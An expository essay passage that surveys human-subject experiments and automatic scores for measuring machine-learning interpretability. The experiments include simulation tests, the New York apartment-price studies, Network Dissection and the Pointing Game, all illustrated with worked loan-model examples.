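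Zhou and Danks also treat interpretability as relative to an audience, according to *A Framework for Generating Artificial Datasets* (2025). They say engineers, users and the people affected by a system have different goals, and argue that interpretability needs to be measured against those goals.

The same reader may also have different tasks. Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguished global questions, such as which features generally govern the formation of galaxies, from local ones, such as why a bank rejected a particular application. They suspected that people's specific worries, and how precisely they can state them, also matter. Someone may be curious about how self-driving cars make decisions, may want to check that they drive safely in cities, or may have a specific list of situations to test.

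An auditor at the bank could have similar tasks. If she has twenty test applicants to check, she only needs to trace twenty predictions, which is quicker with the tree. If she wants to know whether a higher debt ever helps an applicant, she can check the sign of one coefficient in the linear model, provided debt enters it only once. In the tree, she would have to compare the outcomes on both sides of every question about debt.

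The time available also matters. A doctor at a bedside or a plant operator has to understand an explanation quickly, while a scientist may spend days on one. Suppose a clerk has to find the easiest change that would get a refused applicant his loan, and each step of arithmetic takes her ten seconds. If she has one minute, the tree is better, because she can trace its ten questions and see whether a different answer to the last one would lead to an approval. With the linear model, she would complete only six of the 60 steps.

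If she has an hour, the linear model is better. After ten minutes she knows how far the applicant's score falls short, and in another five she can divide the shortfall by each coefficient to find how much each feature would have to change. With the tree, she might have to check the paths to all 1,023 other leaves to be sure of finding the easiest change. At ten seconds each, that would take nearly three hours.

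### What the table of tasks and methods could reveal

To find out which of these factors matter, Doshi-Velez and Kim suggested analysing their imagined table of tasks and methods by matrix factorisation, a technique that recommendation systems use to predict which films a viewer will like from the ratings of other viewers. Here it would describe every task and every method by a few numbers, and estimate how well a method works for a task by multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. With two numbers each, this gives:

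performance ≈ (a₁ × b₁) + (a₂ × b₂)

The a's describe what the task requires, and the b's describe what the method provides. The algorithm finds these numbers from the data, and researchers then have to work out what they mean. Suppose the first number in each set turned out to represent ease of tracing, and the second ease of understanding the whole model. The bank's tree might have values of 0.9 and 0.1, and its linear model 0.3 and 0.8. For a task that mostly requires tracing, with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the tree would score 0.82 overall and the linear model 0.35. With the weights reversed, the tree would score 0.18 and the linear model 0.75.

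The technique could also show that interpretability has a common scale. If one positive number for each task and one number for each method were enough to reproduce the table, every task would rank the methods in the same order, and each method's number would be its position on that scale. Doshi-Velez and Kim seem to have expected more than one dimension, because they proposed separate lists of factors for tasks and for methods.

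Filling the table would require collections of real problems with experts available to assess each method. They thought these collections would be harder to build than ordinary datasets. In the meantime, they suggested testing the suspected factors one at a time in cheaper experiments with simulated tasks.

### Can a subjective quantity be measured?

Psychologists regularly measure skills and traits that vary from person to person. Broniatowski mentions numeracy (skill with numbers) and the Need for Cognition Scale, which measures how much people like mental effort. The Cognitive Reflection Test measures whether people tend to deliberate or trust their first intuition, although its results also correlate with numeracy and intelligence. He concludes that no single measure of interpretability applies to all humans, but that researchers may be able to define one for a particular audience, based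 on the skills and traits they expect it to have.

This seems right, and it would be enough for many practical purposes. A bank that wants a model for its own clerks can test a sample of them and choose the model they do best with. But each audience would have its own scale, and a mixed audience would bring back the problem of choosing weights. If clerks do better with the tree and auditors with the linear model, the average result depends on how many of each took the test.

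Lipton agreed that what counts as a "reasonable" time to step through a model is subjective, but thought that human abilities are limited enough for the ambiguity to span only several orders of magnitude. A minute and a week, for example, differ by a factor of about 10,000, or four orders of magnitude. A network that takes almost four months to trace by hand is too slow whether the limit is a minute or a week, and the original loan tree is quick enough in either case. So people can agree on extreme cases without agreeing on a definition. But the bank's two larger models fall between these extremes, as do many of the models that researchers want to compare.

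One could also reply that accuracy has the same problem, yet nobody considers it unmeasurable. Broniatowski describes several hypothetical programs for detecting malicious accounts online. A logistic regression model has a precision of 0.859 (85.9% of the accounts it flags are malicious) and a recall of 0.617 (it finds 61.7% of the malicious accounts). A naive Bayes model has a lower precision, 0.563, but a higher recall, 0.897. Neither is better on both measures, so they are only partially ordered, like the tree and the linear model.

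Practitioners usually combine precision and recall into one score. The most common, F1, ranks logistic regression above naive Bayes, 0.718 to 0.692. F2, which gives more weight to recall, would rank naive Bayes higher, 0.80 to 0.65, so the accuracy ranking also depends on the choice of weights.

Predictions can be scored because they have right answers. Once someone has recorded which accounts were malicious, anybody can calculate precision, recall and any combination of them. Li and colleagues attribute the difficulty of evaluating interpretability mainly to the lack of such a ground truth. People can label a photograph as showing a cat, but they cannot label it with the true interpretation of a network's decision, because in most cases that label may not exist or would not be objective. Even where people can supply one, labeling a large dataset takes too much work. Honegger says that classifiers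 have many metrics but explanations have none, because an explanation that is good for one user may not be understandable to another.

Forward simulation avoids this problem because the model's own output is the right answer. Researchers can score how well people predict that output without deciding what the ideal explanation would be, but the score covers only that task.

Some researchers leave the reader's knowledge out of the definition. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) treats interpretability as primarily a feature of a model's form, independent of the data and of anyone's knowledge of the subject. It compares interpretability to description length, or Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given output. This would put all models on a single scale.

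But nobody can calculate the shortest length in general, and it varies with the programming language, which matters most for small models. The physics paper also describes interpretability as a user's ability to "compute, approximate, or describe" a model, and these abilities do not always go together. The bank's linear model is easier to describe than its deep tree, but the tree's predictions are easier to compute by hand. The paper adds that fully understanding a model depends on whether people can query it, whether its code is public, how well its makers documented it and whether others could retrain it. It treats these as separate axes, so it too would leave some models unranked.

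### What a measurement would have to fix

Lipton wrote that researchers who claim a model is transparent can show this directly. If their claim is about post-hoc explanations, they should state an objective and give evidence that the explanations achieve it. Doshi-Velez and Kim wanted researchers to report which factors of the task and the method they had studied, and hoped this would replace vague claims about the interpretability of particular models.

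To compare two models, researchers have to specify the trained models themselves, since the class of decision trees includes both a tree with seven nodes and one with 2,047. They also have to specify what people see, who they are, what they have to do, how long they have and how their answers are scored. A result might read: "Clerks with a year's experience, given a printed copy of the model and two minutes for each applicant, correctly predicted 90% of the tree's outputs and 60% of the linear model's." This would rank the two models for those clerks, but the bank could not tell from it which model its auditors should use.

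The bank could repeat the comparison under other conditions. Two kinds of display, two groups of readers, three tasks and two time limits would give 24 comparisons for one pair of models. If people did better with the same model in all 24, the bank could call that model more interpretable for its purposes without weighting the conditions. If the results were mixed, it would have to decide which readers and tasks mattered most.

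## Experiments in which people trace and predict models

Researchers have run several experiments of the kind the bank would need, in which people work with a model and have their answers scored. In most, participants predicted what a model would output. In others, they made their own judgements with the model's help. The display that made a model easiest to predict did not always lead to better judgements.

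### Tables, trees and rules

Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues (2011) compared decision tables, decision trees and rules as ways of writing down a model. All three can express the same decisions, so the bank could turn its original loan tree into four if-then rules, one for each outcome, or into a table with four rows. Schmidt and Biessmann (2019) report in *Quantifying Interpretability and Trust in Machine Learning Systems* that Huysmans and colleagues measured how quickly and accurately people could reproduce a model's decisions. Their participants were skilled and worked in a fairly controlled setting.

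In the same year, Allahyari and Lavesson studied how understandable such models seem to people. They found that people saw trees as more understandable than rule-based models, according to Slack, Friedler and colleagues in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019). However, someone who finds a tree clearer may still make more mistakes with it.

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, kept to one form of model and made it more or less complex. Doshi-Velez and Kim were both on the team. The form was the decision set, a collection of if-then rules, and the researchers varied three things:

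- the size of the set, meaning the number of lines and the number of terms in each line's output
- its cognitive chunks, meaning how many combined conditions it contained and whether each one had a name
- how often the same input conditions appeared in it

*How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), an earlier paper on the same three factors, contains an example of a named chunk. In its rules about aliens, an alien who is checking the news or coughing is "windy", and later rules can use that word. The 2018 hypothesis was that extra chunks would slow people down by giving them more lines to consider. The 2019 paper added the hypothesis that people would be faster with a named chunk than with the same long clause repeated in full.

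Lage and colleagues ran six studies with 150 people in each. Participants had to simulate the rules, check a proposed output, or reason about a changed input. According to Slack and colleagues' summary, more complex rules took people longer, but complexity had no significant connection with accuracy. People seem to have coped with harder rules by spending more time on them. A bank could therefore ignore the difference if its clerks had unlimited time, but with a limit of two minutes per applicant, they might make more mistakes on the complex rules.

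### Three model classes, one test

Lage and colleagues compared decision sets only with each other, whereas Slack and colleagues compared three model classes: decision trees, neural networks and logistic regression. Logistic regression turns a weighted sum into a number between 0 and 1 and outputs "yes" if the number is at least 0.5. Slack and colleagues recruited 1,000 people through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, and analysed the answers of the 930 who passed a simple addition test and said they had really tried.

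Each participant worked with one model of each class. The tree appeared as an ordinary diagram. For logistic regression, participants filled in a worksheet that led them through each multiplication and addition. The network had a similar worksheet for every unit. The first question was a forward simulation on one input. Then one value in that input changed slightly, and participants had to give the new output. They could see their earlier calculations but had no blanks for redoing them. Half of the correct answers were "yes", so guessing would score 50% on either question.

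| | Simulation | "What if" question | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

Participants did significantly better with trees than with the other two classes on both questions. They also did significantly better with logistic regression than with the neural network on the "what if" question, but not on simulation, perhaps because the two worksheets were so alike. On the neural network's "what if" question, they did no better than chance.

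These scores are low for models with only two to five input features. If participants who failed to work out an answer tossed a coin, a score of 77% would mean that only 54% had worked it out. The same calculation gives 27% for simulating logistic regression, 20% for simulating the network, and 7% for the network's "what if" question.

Slack and colleagues also tested a proxy for interpretability, the number of operations a computer performs to process one input. In their example, a path through five questions of a tree takes 17 operations and a path through ten takes 32. Participants took longer as the count rose, sometimes more than 30 minutes for a neural network. Accuracy clearly fell as the count rose for trees, but not for the other two classes of model. These results provide some of the validation that Doshi-Velez and Kim had asked for, but mainly for using the proxy to predict how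 long people take. They don't show why participants did so badly with the networks. The largest networks needed more than 100 operations, far more than any other model, so the cause could be the number of operations or something else about networks.

The trees ranked as the easiest models for these participants, with these displays and questions. But the data were synthetic, with features called a, b and c, so participants could not use knowledge of the subject. The researchers had also planned a dataset with ten features but dropped it after seeing how long people took in pilot studies, so the ranking does not extend to trees as large as the bank's second one.

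### How much an explanation adds

Slack's participants had the whole model in front of them. People who use a large neural network have to rely on a post-hoc explanation instead, and researchers can test whether it helps by subtracting one score from another:

gain = share of correct predictions with the explanation − share of correct predictions without it

Suppose the bank's clerks try to predict a network's decisions on 50 applications. They get 31 right (62%) without explanations and 38 right (76%) with them, a gain of 14 percentage points.

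The subtraction is simple, but a test can easily inflate the result. If an explanation of a refusal includes the network's estimated probability of refusing, people can read the answer from it. If the network is usually right, people can score well by judging the applicants themselves. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, designed an experiment to avoid both problems. They chose cases so that the model was wrong as often as it was right, and in the forward simulation test they explained different cases from the ones participants had to predict.

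In that test, participants studied 16 examples with the model's outputs and then predicted its outputs on new inputs. They then studied the same examples with explanations and predicted the outputs on the new inputs again. In the counterfactual test, they saw an input, the model's output and an edited version of the input, and predicted the output for the edited version. They did this first without an explanation of the original output and then with one. The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics, and they gave 2,166 responses. One model classified film reviews as positive or negative, and the other predicted from personal records whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year.

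Hase and Bansal tested five explanation methods and found clear gains for two:

- LIME fits a simple linear model to a black box's behaviour around one input. On the income data it raised accuracy by 11.25 points from an average of about 71%, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 2 to 20 points. On film reviews the gain was 1 point, which was not significant.
- The prototype method shows the most similar typical example. It raised accuracy on counterfactual questions by 9.5 points from an average of about 63%, with an interval from 1 to 18. On forward simulation accuracy fell by 2.6 points, which was also not significant.

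Even these two gains may be due to chance. Hase and Bansal reported 20 such changes in accuracy, grouped by type of data and type of test, and two were significant at the 5% level. If none of the methods had worked, we would still expect about one of the 20 to be significant.

One failure involved a sentence about a "bittersweet film", which the model rated as positive. The rating became negative after an edit changed "bittersweet" to "teary" and replaced two other words. A method called Anchor had explained the original rating with the single word "bittersweet". This told participants what was enough for a positive rating, but not what would happen without the word. Participants given explanations from the various methods predicted the new rating correctly in only 7 of 13 responses.

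Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) still recommend the formula in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal mechanisms of neural networks. They call the gain "explanation utility". To measure it, researchers show people explanations of a network's components, ask them to predict its behaviour on inputs they have not seen, and subtract the accuracy of a baseline without explanations. A second measure, "debugging utility", applies the same subtraction to the share of model errors that people fix.

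Barez and colleagues count human interpretability as one of five dimensions for judging a method. Another is causal validity, which researchers test by changing parts of the network and recording what happens to its output. Barez and colleagues also warn that an explanation may be clear to interpretability researchers but opaque to experts in the subject, or the reverse.

The gain is more useful for comparing explanations than for comparing models. Suppose explanations raise clerks' accuracy at predicting a neural network from 60% to 80%, while notes beside a small decision tree raise it from 95% to 97%. The gain is ten times larger for the network, but the clerks still predict the tree far better. To rank the models, the bank should compare 80% with 97%.

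### Apartment prices in New York

The experiments so far measured how well participants could predict a model's output. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, also tested whether people made better use of a model they could predict. They regard interpretability as a property that nobody can measure directly, so researchers can only change things that might affect it, such as the number of features, and measure what people then do.

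They ran four experiments with 3,800 people from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and registered their hypotheses in advance. The task was to estimate the prices of apartments on the Upper West Side of Manhattan with help from a linear model. The simplest version of the model used two features:

price = 350,000 × bathrooms + 1,000 × square feet − 260,000

For an apartment with one bathroom and 925 square feet, this gives $1,015,000. The other version kept these three numbers and added coefficients for six more features, such as the maintenance fee and the distance to the subway. Participants saw predictions rounded to the nearest $100,000. The researchers chose apartments for which both versions gave the same rounded prediction, with one exception among the unusual cases.

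The first experiment randomly assigned 1,250 people to five conditions. In four of them, people saw a model that used either two or eight features, with its coefficients either shown (clear) or hidden (black box). The fifth group had no model. Everyone saw all eight facts about each apartment. Because the four groups with a model got nearly the same advice, any difference between them had to come from how the model looked.

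After ten practice apartments, participants went through twelve more. For each one, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the actual price. These answers gave three measures. Suppose a participant guesses that the model will predict $1,200,000, and it predicts $1,000,000. Her simulation error is $200,000. If she then estimates the price at $950,000, she deviates from the model by $50,000. If the apartment actually sold for $925,000, her prediction error is $25,000.

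On the first ten apartments, which were ordinary, people who saw the clear model with two features had by far the lowest simulation error, as the researchers had predicted. The researchers had also predicted that these people would follow the model more closely than people who saw the black box with eight features, but they found no significant difference, although they had recruited enough people for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $50,000. In all four groups, people did better on average than those without a model but worse than the model itself, so following it more closely would have helped.

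### Three bathrooms and one bedroom

The researchers included the last two apartments because the model overvalues them. It adds $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. Apartment 12, which the researchers invented, had one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The model valued it at about $1.5 million, and more than $1 million of that came from the bathrooms.

People with a clear model stayed closer to the inflated prediction than people with a black box, even though the clear model showed the figure of $350,000 per bathroom, which might be expected to help people spot the mistake. Both groups gave higher estimates than people who had no model.

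Apartment 11 was a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms. It had sold for $649,000, but the two-feature model predicted $1,190,000. The evidence from this apartment is more mixed. People with clear models estimated the price less accurately than people with black boxes, but the two groups did not differ significantly in how far they deviated from the model's prediction. People with no model estimated the price most accurately.

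Manhattan prices may have confused people from elsewhere, so in the second experiment, with 750 new participants, the researchers divided prices by ten to bring them close to typical American ones. The main results were the same. The clear model with two features was the easiest to simulate, people followed it no more closely than the other models, and clear models made people worse at correcting the price of apartment 12.

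The third experiment, with 1,000 people, used a measure from research on how people take advice:

weight of advice = size of the change in a person's estimate ÷ distance between the first estimate and the model's prediction

Someone who starts at $800,000, sees a prediction of $1,000,000 and moves to $900,000 has a weight of advice of 0.5. Again the researchers found no significant difference between the clear model with two features and the black box with eight. Telling one group that the black box's predictions came from a human expert made no significant difference either.

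But in this experiment, people with clear models were no worse at correcting the mistakes. They had estimated all twelve prices before seeing a model, and could see their first estimate while making the final one. In the earlier experiments, participants had instead seen their guess of what the model would predict. The researchers suspected two causes for the earlier difference. A display full of coefficients may have distracted people from the apartment's odd layout. And those who could simulate the model well had just written down a price that was far too high, which may have pulled their own estimate upwards. People with a black box often wrongly assumed that the model would adjust for the layout, so they wrote down a lower number.

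The fourth experiment tested the first of these causes. The researchers recruited 800 new participants and did not ask them to simulate the model, which removed the high number from the page. They used only the version with two features, and half the participants saw a warning that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, people with the clear model again corrected its mistakes less than people with the black box. Both groups corrected mistakes more when they saw the warning, and the difference between them was no longer significant.

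In the first two experiments, people shown the clear model with eight features did worst at simulating the model, following it and predicting prices. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so it is weaker evidence than their main results, but it fits the idea that the display gave people too much to read.

### Choosing the better of two models

In *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020) asked 796 people on Mechanical Turk to make a different decision. Participants compared explanations of two models that predicted Airbnb listing prices, and chose the model they thought would be more accurate in practice. One model was trained on listings in New York and the other on listings in Los Angeles. The researchers tested both on New York listings, so the New York model was the right answer.

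Each explanation was a bar chart of the one to nineteen features that mattered most. Some charts showed the coefficients of linear models, and others came from SHAP, a post-hoc method that divides a prediction among the features. A control group saw random bars, which the researchers called a "placebo explanation".

They found no evidence that the number of features affected people's choices. The estimated effect was 0.02 on the scale of their statistical model, with a 95% interval from −0.03 to 0.06. This doesn't contradict Poursabzi-Sangdeh's result, since predicting a model's output and judging its accuracy are different tasks. A short list of features is easier to remember, but it may not help people much in judging whether the model learned from the wrong city.

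The kind of explanation had no consistent effect either. On one version of the data, people chose correctly 55.1% of the time with ridge regression (a linear model trained with a penalty on large coefficients), 52.6% with SHAP and 49.5% with the placebo. On another version with eight extra features, the figures were 46.7%, 69.5% and 60.2%, so people did better with the placebo's random bars than with ridge regression's coefficients. Dinu and colleagues suggest that people without useful information may have chosen whichever model had the lower error on the screen. That rule would have been right in five of ten cases in the first version and six of ten in the second, very close to the placebo results.

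### Speed and agreement in a single score

People can use an explanation without knowing that it comes from a model. In an experiment by Schmidt and Biessmann, workers on Mechanical Turk read film reviews and marked each as positive or negative. Some saw plain text, while others saw three highlighted words that had mattered to a model's prediction. Nobody saw the prediction itself. The researchers scored the explanations by how readily people reproduced the model's outputs:

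score = information shared by people's answers and the model's outputs ÷ average response time

Information is measured in bits. If a model predicts "positive" half the time and a person agrees with 50% of its predictions of each kind, their answers share no information. Agreement of 80% gives 0.28 bits, 90% gives 0.53 bits, and 100% gives one bit. With plain text, people scored 0.020 bits per second. Highlights from LIME raised this to 0.045, and highlights from a simpler method, COVAR, raised it to 0.072. With COVAR, people were also more accurate about the reviews (84.5% against 78.0%) and faster (6.7 seconds against 8.9).

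Like any combined score, this one sets how much speed can make up for lower agreement with the model. Someone who agrees with the model 80% of the time and takes four seconds scores 0.070, while someone who agrees 90% of the time and takes eight seconds scores slightly less, at 0.066. That trade-off may be acceptable for sorting film reviews, but a hospital would probably prefer the person who is slower and agrees more often.

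Agreement may also have little to do with understanding. The model was right about 87% of the time, so a careful reader would often agree with it without knowing how it worked. Hase and Bansal avoided this problem by including as many wrong outputs as right ones. Schmidt and Biessmann instead calculated a "trust coefficient", which divides the original score by the score people would get if their answers were compared with the true answers rather than the model's outputs. A coefficient above one means that people's answers followed the model more than the truth. For film reviews, the coefficient was 0.71 with plain text, 0.96 with LIME and 1.2 with COVAR. COVAR therefore had the best score but also led people to repeat the model's mistakes.

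### When the measures disagree

Accuracy at predicting a model's output is the closest of these measures to simulatability, as long as people can't score well just by knowing the subject. Response time measures the effort of predicting. If time rises while accuracy stays the same, as it did for Lage and colleagues, people can still predict the harder model, but with more effort. If people take half an hour and still often get the answer wrong, as some did with Slack's networks, more time is unlikely to be enough.

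People's confidence in a model and their ratings of an explanation are poor guides to the other measures. In Poursabzi-Sangdeh's first experiment, people were slightly more confident in the clear model with two features than in the black box with eight, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but they followed its predictions no more closely. The difference in confidence was not significant in the second experiment. Hase and Bansal asked participants to rate from 1 to 7 whether each explanation showed why the system "thought what it did". They found no evidence that higher ratings went with more correct predictions. An explanation that combined four methods earned an average rating of 5.1 on the income data, but it improved accuracy there by only a third of a percentage point. Researchers who only ask people which explanation they prefer could easily choose one that doesn't help people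 predict the model.

Most users of a model care about the quality of their decisions, which depends on more than understanding the model. To correct the price of apartment 12, a person had to know what the model would predict and also notice that hardly anyone needs three bathrooms for one bedroom. The coefficients are enough to work out the prediction, but they don't show that the layout is odd, so someone can simulate the model well and still use it badly. Similarly, a loan officer could predict every refusal by the bank's tree without noticing that it refuses people who would have repaid.

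People can also make good decisions without understanding a model. On ordinary apartments, a person who simply copied the black box would have done better than the average participant. A hospital may not need its doctors to understand a model to get good decisions on ordinary cases, but they need that understanding, or some other warning, when a case is unusual.

### Was it the model or the display?

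A defender of clear models could reply that the apartment experiments exposed a bad interface rather than an unintelligible model, and the evidence for this is quite strong. The model with two features is about as simple as a model can be, and a short warning removed the harm that its clear display had caused. The researchers had found the flaw by reading the coefficients, so they knew to invent an apartment with three bathrooms. They write that finding it would have been harder with a black box.

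But the warning also helped people with the black box, and once they had it, the clear display gave no measurable advantage. So the fourth experiment is evidence against the claim that the clear model does harm, but it doesn't show that seeing the coefficients helps ordinary users catch mistakes. A bank could also produce such warnings without a clear model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest training a second model to detect unusual cases. They also suggest asking people for their own estimate first, and hiding the coefficients until someone requests them.

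A critic can blame almost any failure in these tests on the display rather than the model. Slack and colleagues argue that if people cannot simulate a model or answer "what if" questions about it, we should not call it locally interpretable, meaning understandable for one input and small changes to it. Yet their participants worked through the neural network on pages of worksheets, and a better display might have helped. Hase and Bansal's participants had to remember what they had learned from 16 examples, which some said was difficult. Success in such a test shows that those people can understand the model with that display, but failure is weaker evidence because another display might work. Someone who blames the display still has to build a better one and run the test again.

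## The first scores for comparing neural networks

Slack's participants used worksheets to trace networks with at most five input features. Networks that recognise objects in photographs are far too large for that, and researchers often want to compare dozens of them. For this they turned to scores that a computer can calculate. The survey by Li and colleagues lists four approaches, all for image classifiers:

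- Network Dissection: count the concepts from a collection of labelled images that match single units in the network.
- The Pointing Game: check whether an explanation of the network's output points to the right object.
- Consensus: compare the network's explanations with the average explanation of many networks.
- Unusual images: compare the network's errors with the errors people make on the same images.

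The last approach needs people to classify the images, but none of the four tests whether anyone understands the network.

### Matching units to labels

Researchers had noticed that some single units in image networks seemed to respond to one recognisable thing. For example, one unit in a network trained to classify places responded to table lamps. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) set out to count such units automatically.

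"Network Dissection" first needed pictures in which people had already marked the concepts, so it merged five existing collections into one, called Broden. Broden has labels for 584 kinds of object, 468 scenes, 234 parts of objects, 47 textures, 32 materials and 11 colours. Scene and texture labels apply to a whole image, but most others apply to individual pixels. A pixel can have several labels, so a black pixel on a cat's leg is labelled "cat", "leg" and "black".

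The networks were convolutional, which means that each unit produces a grid of values, one for each region of the image. Bau and colleagues scored a unit in four steps:

1. Run every Broden image through the network and record the unit's grid of values.
2. Find the threshold that only the highest 0.5% of these values exceed, across all regions of all images. The unit "fires" wherever its value is above the threshold.
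3. Enlarge each grid to the size of the labels, so that the places where the unit fires become a set of pixels.
4. Compare these pixels with the pixels that carry each label.

For the comparison they used this formula, adding up the pixels over all images that have a label of the same category:

overlap = pixels where the unit fires and the concept is present ÷ pixels where at least one of these is true

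Suppose a unit fires on 50,000 pixels, lamps cover 80,000 pixels, and 10,000 pixels are in both groups. Together the two groups cover 50,000 + 80,000 − 10,000 = 120,000 pixels, because the shared pixels are counted only once. The overlap score is 10,000 / 120,000, or about 0.083.

Bau and colleagues called a unit a detector for a concept if the overlap was above 0.04, so this unit would be a lamp detector. If a unit passed this threshold for several concepts, they kept only the best match. A layer's score was the number of different concepts with at least one detector, so five lamp detectors would add only one to the score.

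### Moving the cut-off

A cut-off of 0.04 is lenient. The lamp unit would reach it with only 5,000 shared pixels, even though nine-tenths of the pixels where it fired would not show a lamp. Some leniency is reasonable because a coarse grid enlarged to the size of a photograph cannot follow a lamp's outline very closely.

The activation threshold also lowers the scores of units that detect very common concepts, because each unit fires on only about 0.5% of the pixels. If one colour covered a quarter of all pixels, a unit that fired only on that colour would have an overlap of about 0.005 / 0.25 = 0.02, too low to count as a detector.

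Raising the cut-off lowers every score and could reverse a ranking. Suppose layer A has four units whose best matches are dog (0.12), lamp (0.083), sky (0.05) and grass (0.03), and layer B has four whose best matches are car (0.15), wheel (0.11), sofa (0.03) and lamp (0.02).

| Cut-off | Concepts in layer A | Concepts in layer B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 4 | 3 |
| 0.04 | 3 | 2 |
| 0.10 | 1 | 2 |

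Layer A leads until the cut-off is high enough to exclude its weaker matches. Bau and colleagues report that their networks stayed in the same order at different cut-offs, although the counts changed.

### How the networks ranked

Bau and colleagues compared the last convolutional layer of four architectures. ResNet had detectors for the most concepts, followed by VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. The researchers suggested that deeper networks allow greater interpretability. Networks trained to classify places had more detectors than networks trained to classify objects, perhaps because a scene contains many objects that help to identify it.

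The score also depends on the width of the layer. When Bau and colleagues widened AlexNet's last convolutional layer from 256 to 768 units and simplified the layers after it, the network matched many more concepts, while its accuracy fell by half a percentage point. Widening the layer further, to 1,024 or 2,048 units, made no significant difference. A larger network can therefore score as more interpretable on Network Dissection, whereas a larger tree or linear model scores as less interpretable on the older measures, which count nodes and coefficients.

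To check the labels, Bau and colleagues asked raters on Mechanical Turk whether a phrase described most of the image patches that activated a unit most strongly. They used only units for which raters had accepted an earlier description written by a person. In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the human ones. In the first layer, where units respond to simple colours and textures, they accepted 37% of the automatic labels and 82% of the human ones. These results support many of the labels for single units, but the study didn't test whether a person who knew all the labels could predict what the network would do.

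Some mismatches show what a fixed vocabulary leaves out. The automatic label was "chequered" for a unit that people said responded to windows, and "crosswalk" for one they said responded to horizontal lines. Bau and colleagues acknowledge that a unit scores nothing if it matches a concept that people understand but Broden lacks. A network for medical scans could have a unit for every sign a radiologist knows and still score close to zero.

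### Rotating a layer

Some earlier research had suggested that random mixtures of units were just as interpretable as single units. Bau and colleagues tested this on an AlexNet trained to classify places. They replaced the 256 units of its last convolutional layer with 256 weighted mixtures of those units, using random weights that together formed a rotation. If we treat the 256 values as the coordinates of a point, a rotation turns the axes without changing the distances between points.

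With two units, the calculation is short. Suppose one unit responds to dogs and the other to grass. A rotation by 45 degrees gives:

new unit 1 = 0.71 × dog unit + 0.71 × grass unit

new unit 2 = 0.71 × grass unit − 0.71 × dog unit

New unit 1 responds equally to dogs and grass, so it matches neither label well. But no information is lost, because anyone can recover the dog unit by subtracting new unit 2 from new unit 1 and multiplying the result by 0.71.

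The rotated AlexNet layer matched 80% fewer concepts than the original, and smaller rotations caused smaller drops. Bau and colleagues concluded that the units a network learns are a special set of axes, and that interpretability is separate from a network's ability to tell images apart. A longer account, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), also concludes that units are significantly more interpretable than arbitrary axes.

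If the next layer begins by reversing the rotation, the whole network gives the same output for every image. So two networks can behave identically while one scores five times as high as the other. People would do equally well on both in a forward simulation test that gave them only images and outputs to learn from. The score therefore measures how neatly a network divides recognisable concepts among its units, which matters to an engineer who inspects units one by one but not to someone who only sees the network's decisions. A low score is also hard to interpret, because the rotated layer still represents dogs and grass, but in mixtures of units.

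Ordinary training choices can have a similar effect. Batch normalisation, which rescales the values in each layer during training, raised AlexNet's accuracy from 50.0% to 50.5% but significantly reduced the number of concepts. Bau and colleagues suspect that the rescaling makes it easier for training to rotate the axes.

### The Pointing Game

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, designed the Pointing Game to compare explanation methods, and Li and colleagues later listed it as a way to compare networks. The explanations are heat maps that show which parts of an image matter most for a given category. Researchers give the method a category that is present in the image, such as "elephant", and take the highest point on the map. If that point lies on an elephant (or within 15 pixels of one), it is a hit. For each category, they calculate:

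accuracy = hits ÷ (hits + misses)

The researchers then average over the categories, so rare objects count as much as common ones. Because they supply the category, a network can do well even on an image it would have misclassified.

Zhang and colleagues' own method, Excitation Backprop, starts at the output for the category and passes relevance back through the network, layer by layer. Each unit divides its relevance among its inputs in proportion to their contributions. If two inputs have values of 2 and 4 and coefficients of 3 and 0.5, they contribute 6 and 2, so they receive 75% and 25% of the unit's relevance. Inputs with negative coefficients receive nothing. For the category "elephant", a contrastive version makes a second map for "not an elephant" and subtracts it from the first. This removes regions that matter equally to both, such as a zebra beside the elephant.

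Zhang and colleagues tested three networks, VGG16, GoogLeNet and CNN-S, an improved version of AlexNet. They used 40,137 images from a collection called COCO, many of which contain objects of several kinds. The accuracies of four methods were, in per cent:

| Explanation method | CNN-S | VGG16 | GoogLeNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient (how the output responds to each pixel) | 38.7 | 37.1 | 42.6 |
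| Deconvolution | 36.4 | 38.6 | 35.7 |
| Excitation Backprop | 35.0 | 39.5 | 43.6 |
| Contrastive Excitation Backprop | 43.0 | 49.6 | 53.8 |

Zhang and colleagues write that GoogLeNet gave the best results with different methods. It did so with three methods here, but it came last with deconvolution, and the order of the other two networks was reversed with the gradient method. The researchers also calculated the maps from a different layer in each network, which they chose by testing layers on separate images, so the choice of layer may explain some of the differences between networks.

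Always pointing to the centre of the image scored 27.7% on COCO and 69.5% on another collection, PASCAL VOC. The second score was slightly better than one of the explanation methods achieved with CNN-S. A high score on PASCAL VOC may be largely due to photographers putting their subject in the middle.

A hit in the Pointing Game shows that the explanation located the object, but not that a person can understand the decision. If the highest point lies on a dog, we still don't know whether the network relied on the dog's ears, fur or collar. A miss can also be informative. When Zhang and colleagues applied their method to a network that tags photographs, the map for "father" mostly highlighted the child, which would count as a miss in the Pointing Game. They inferred that the network's use of the "father" tag may depend strongly on the presence of a child, which is easy to understand and useful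 to know.

### Agreement with a committee

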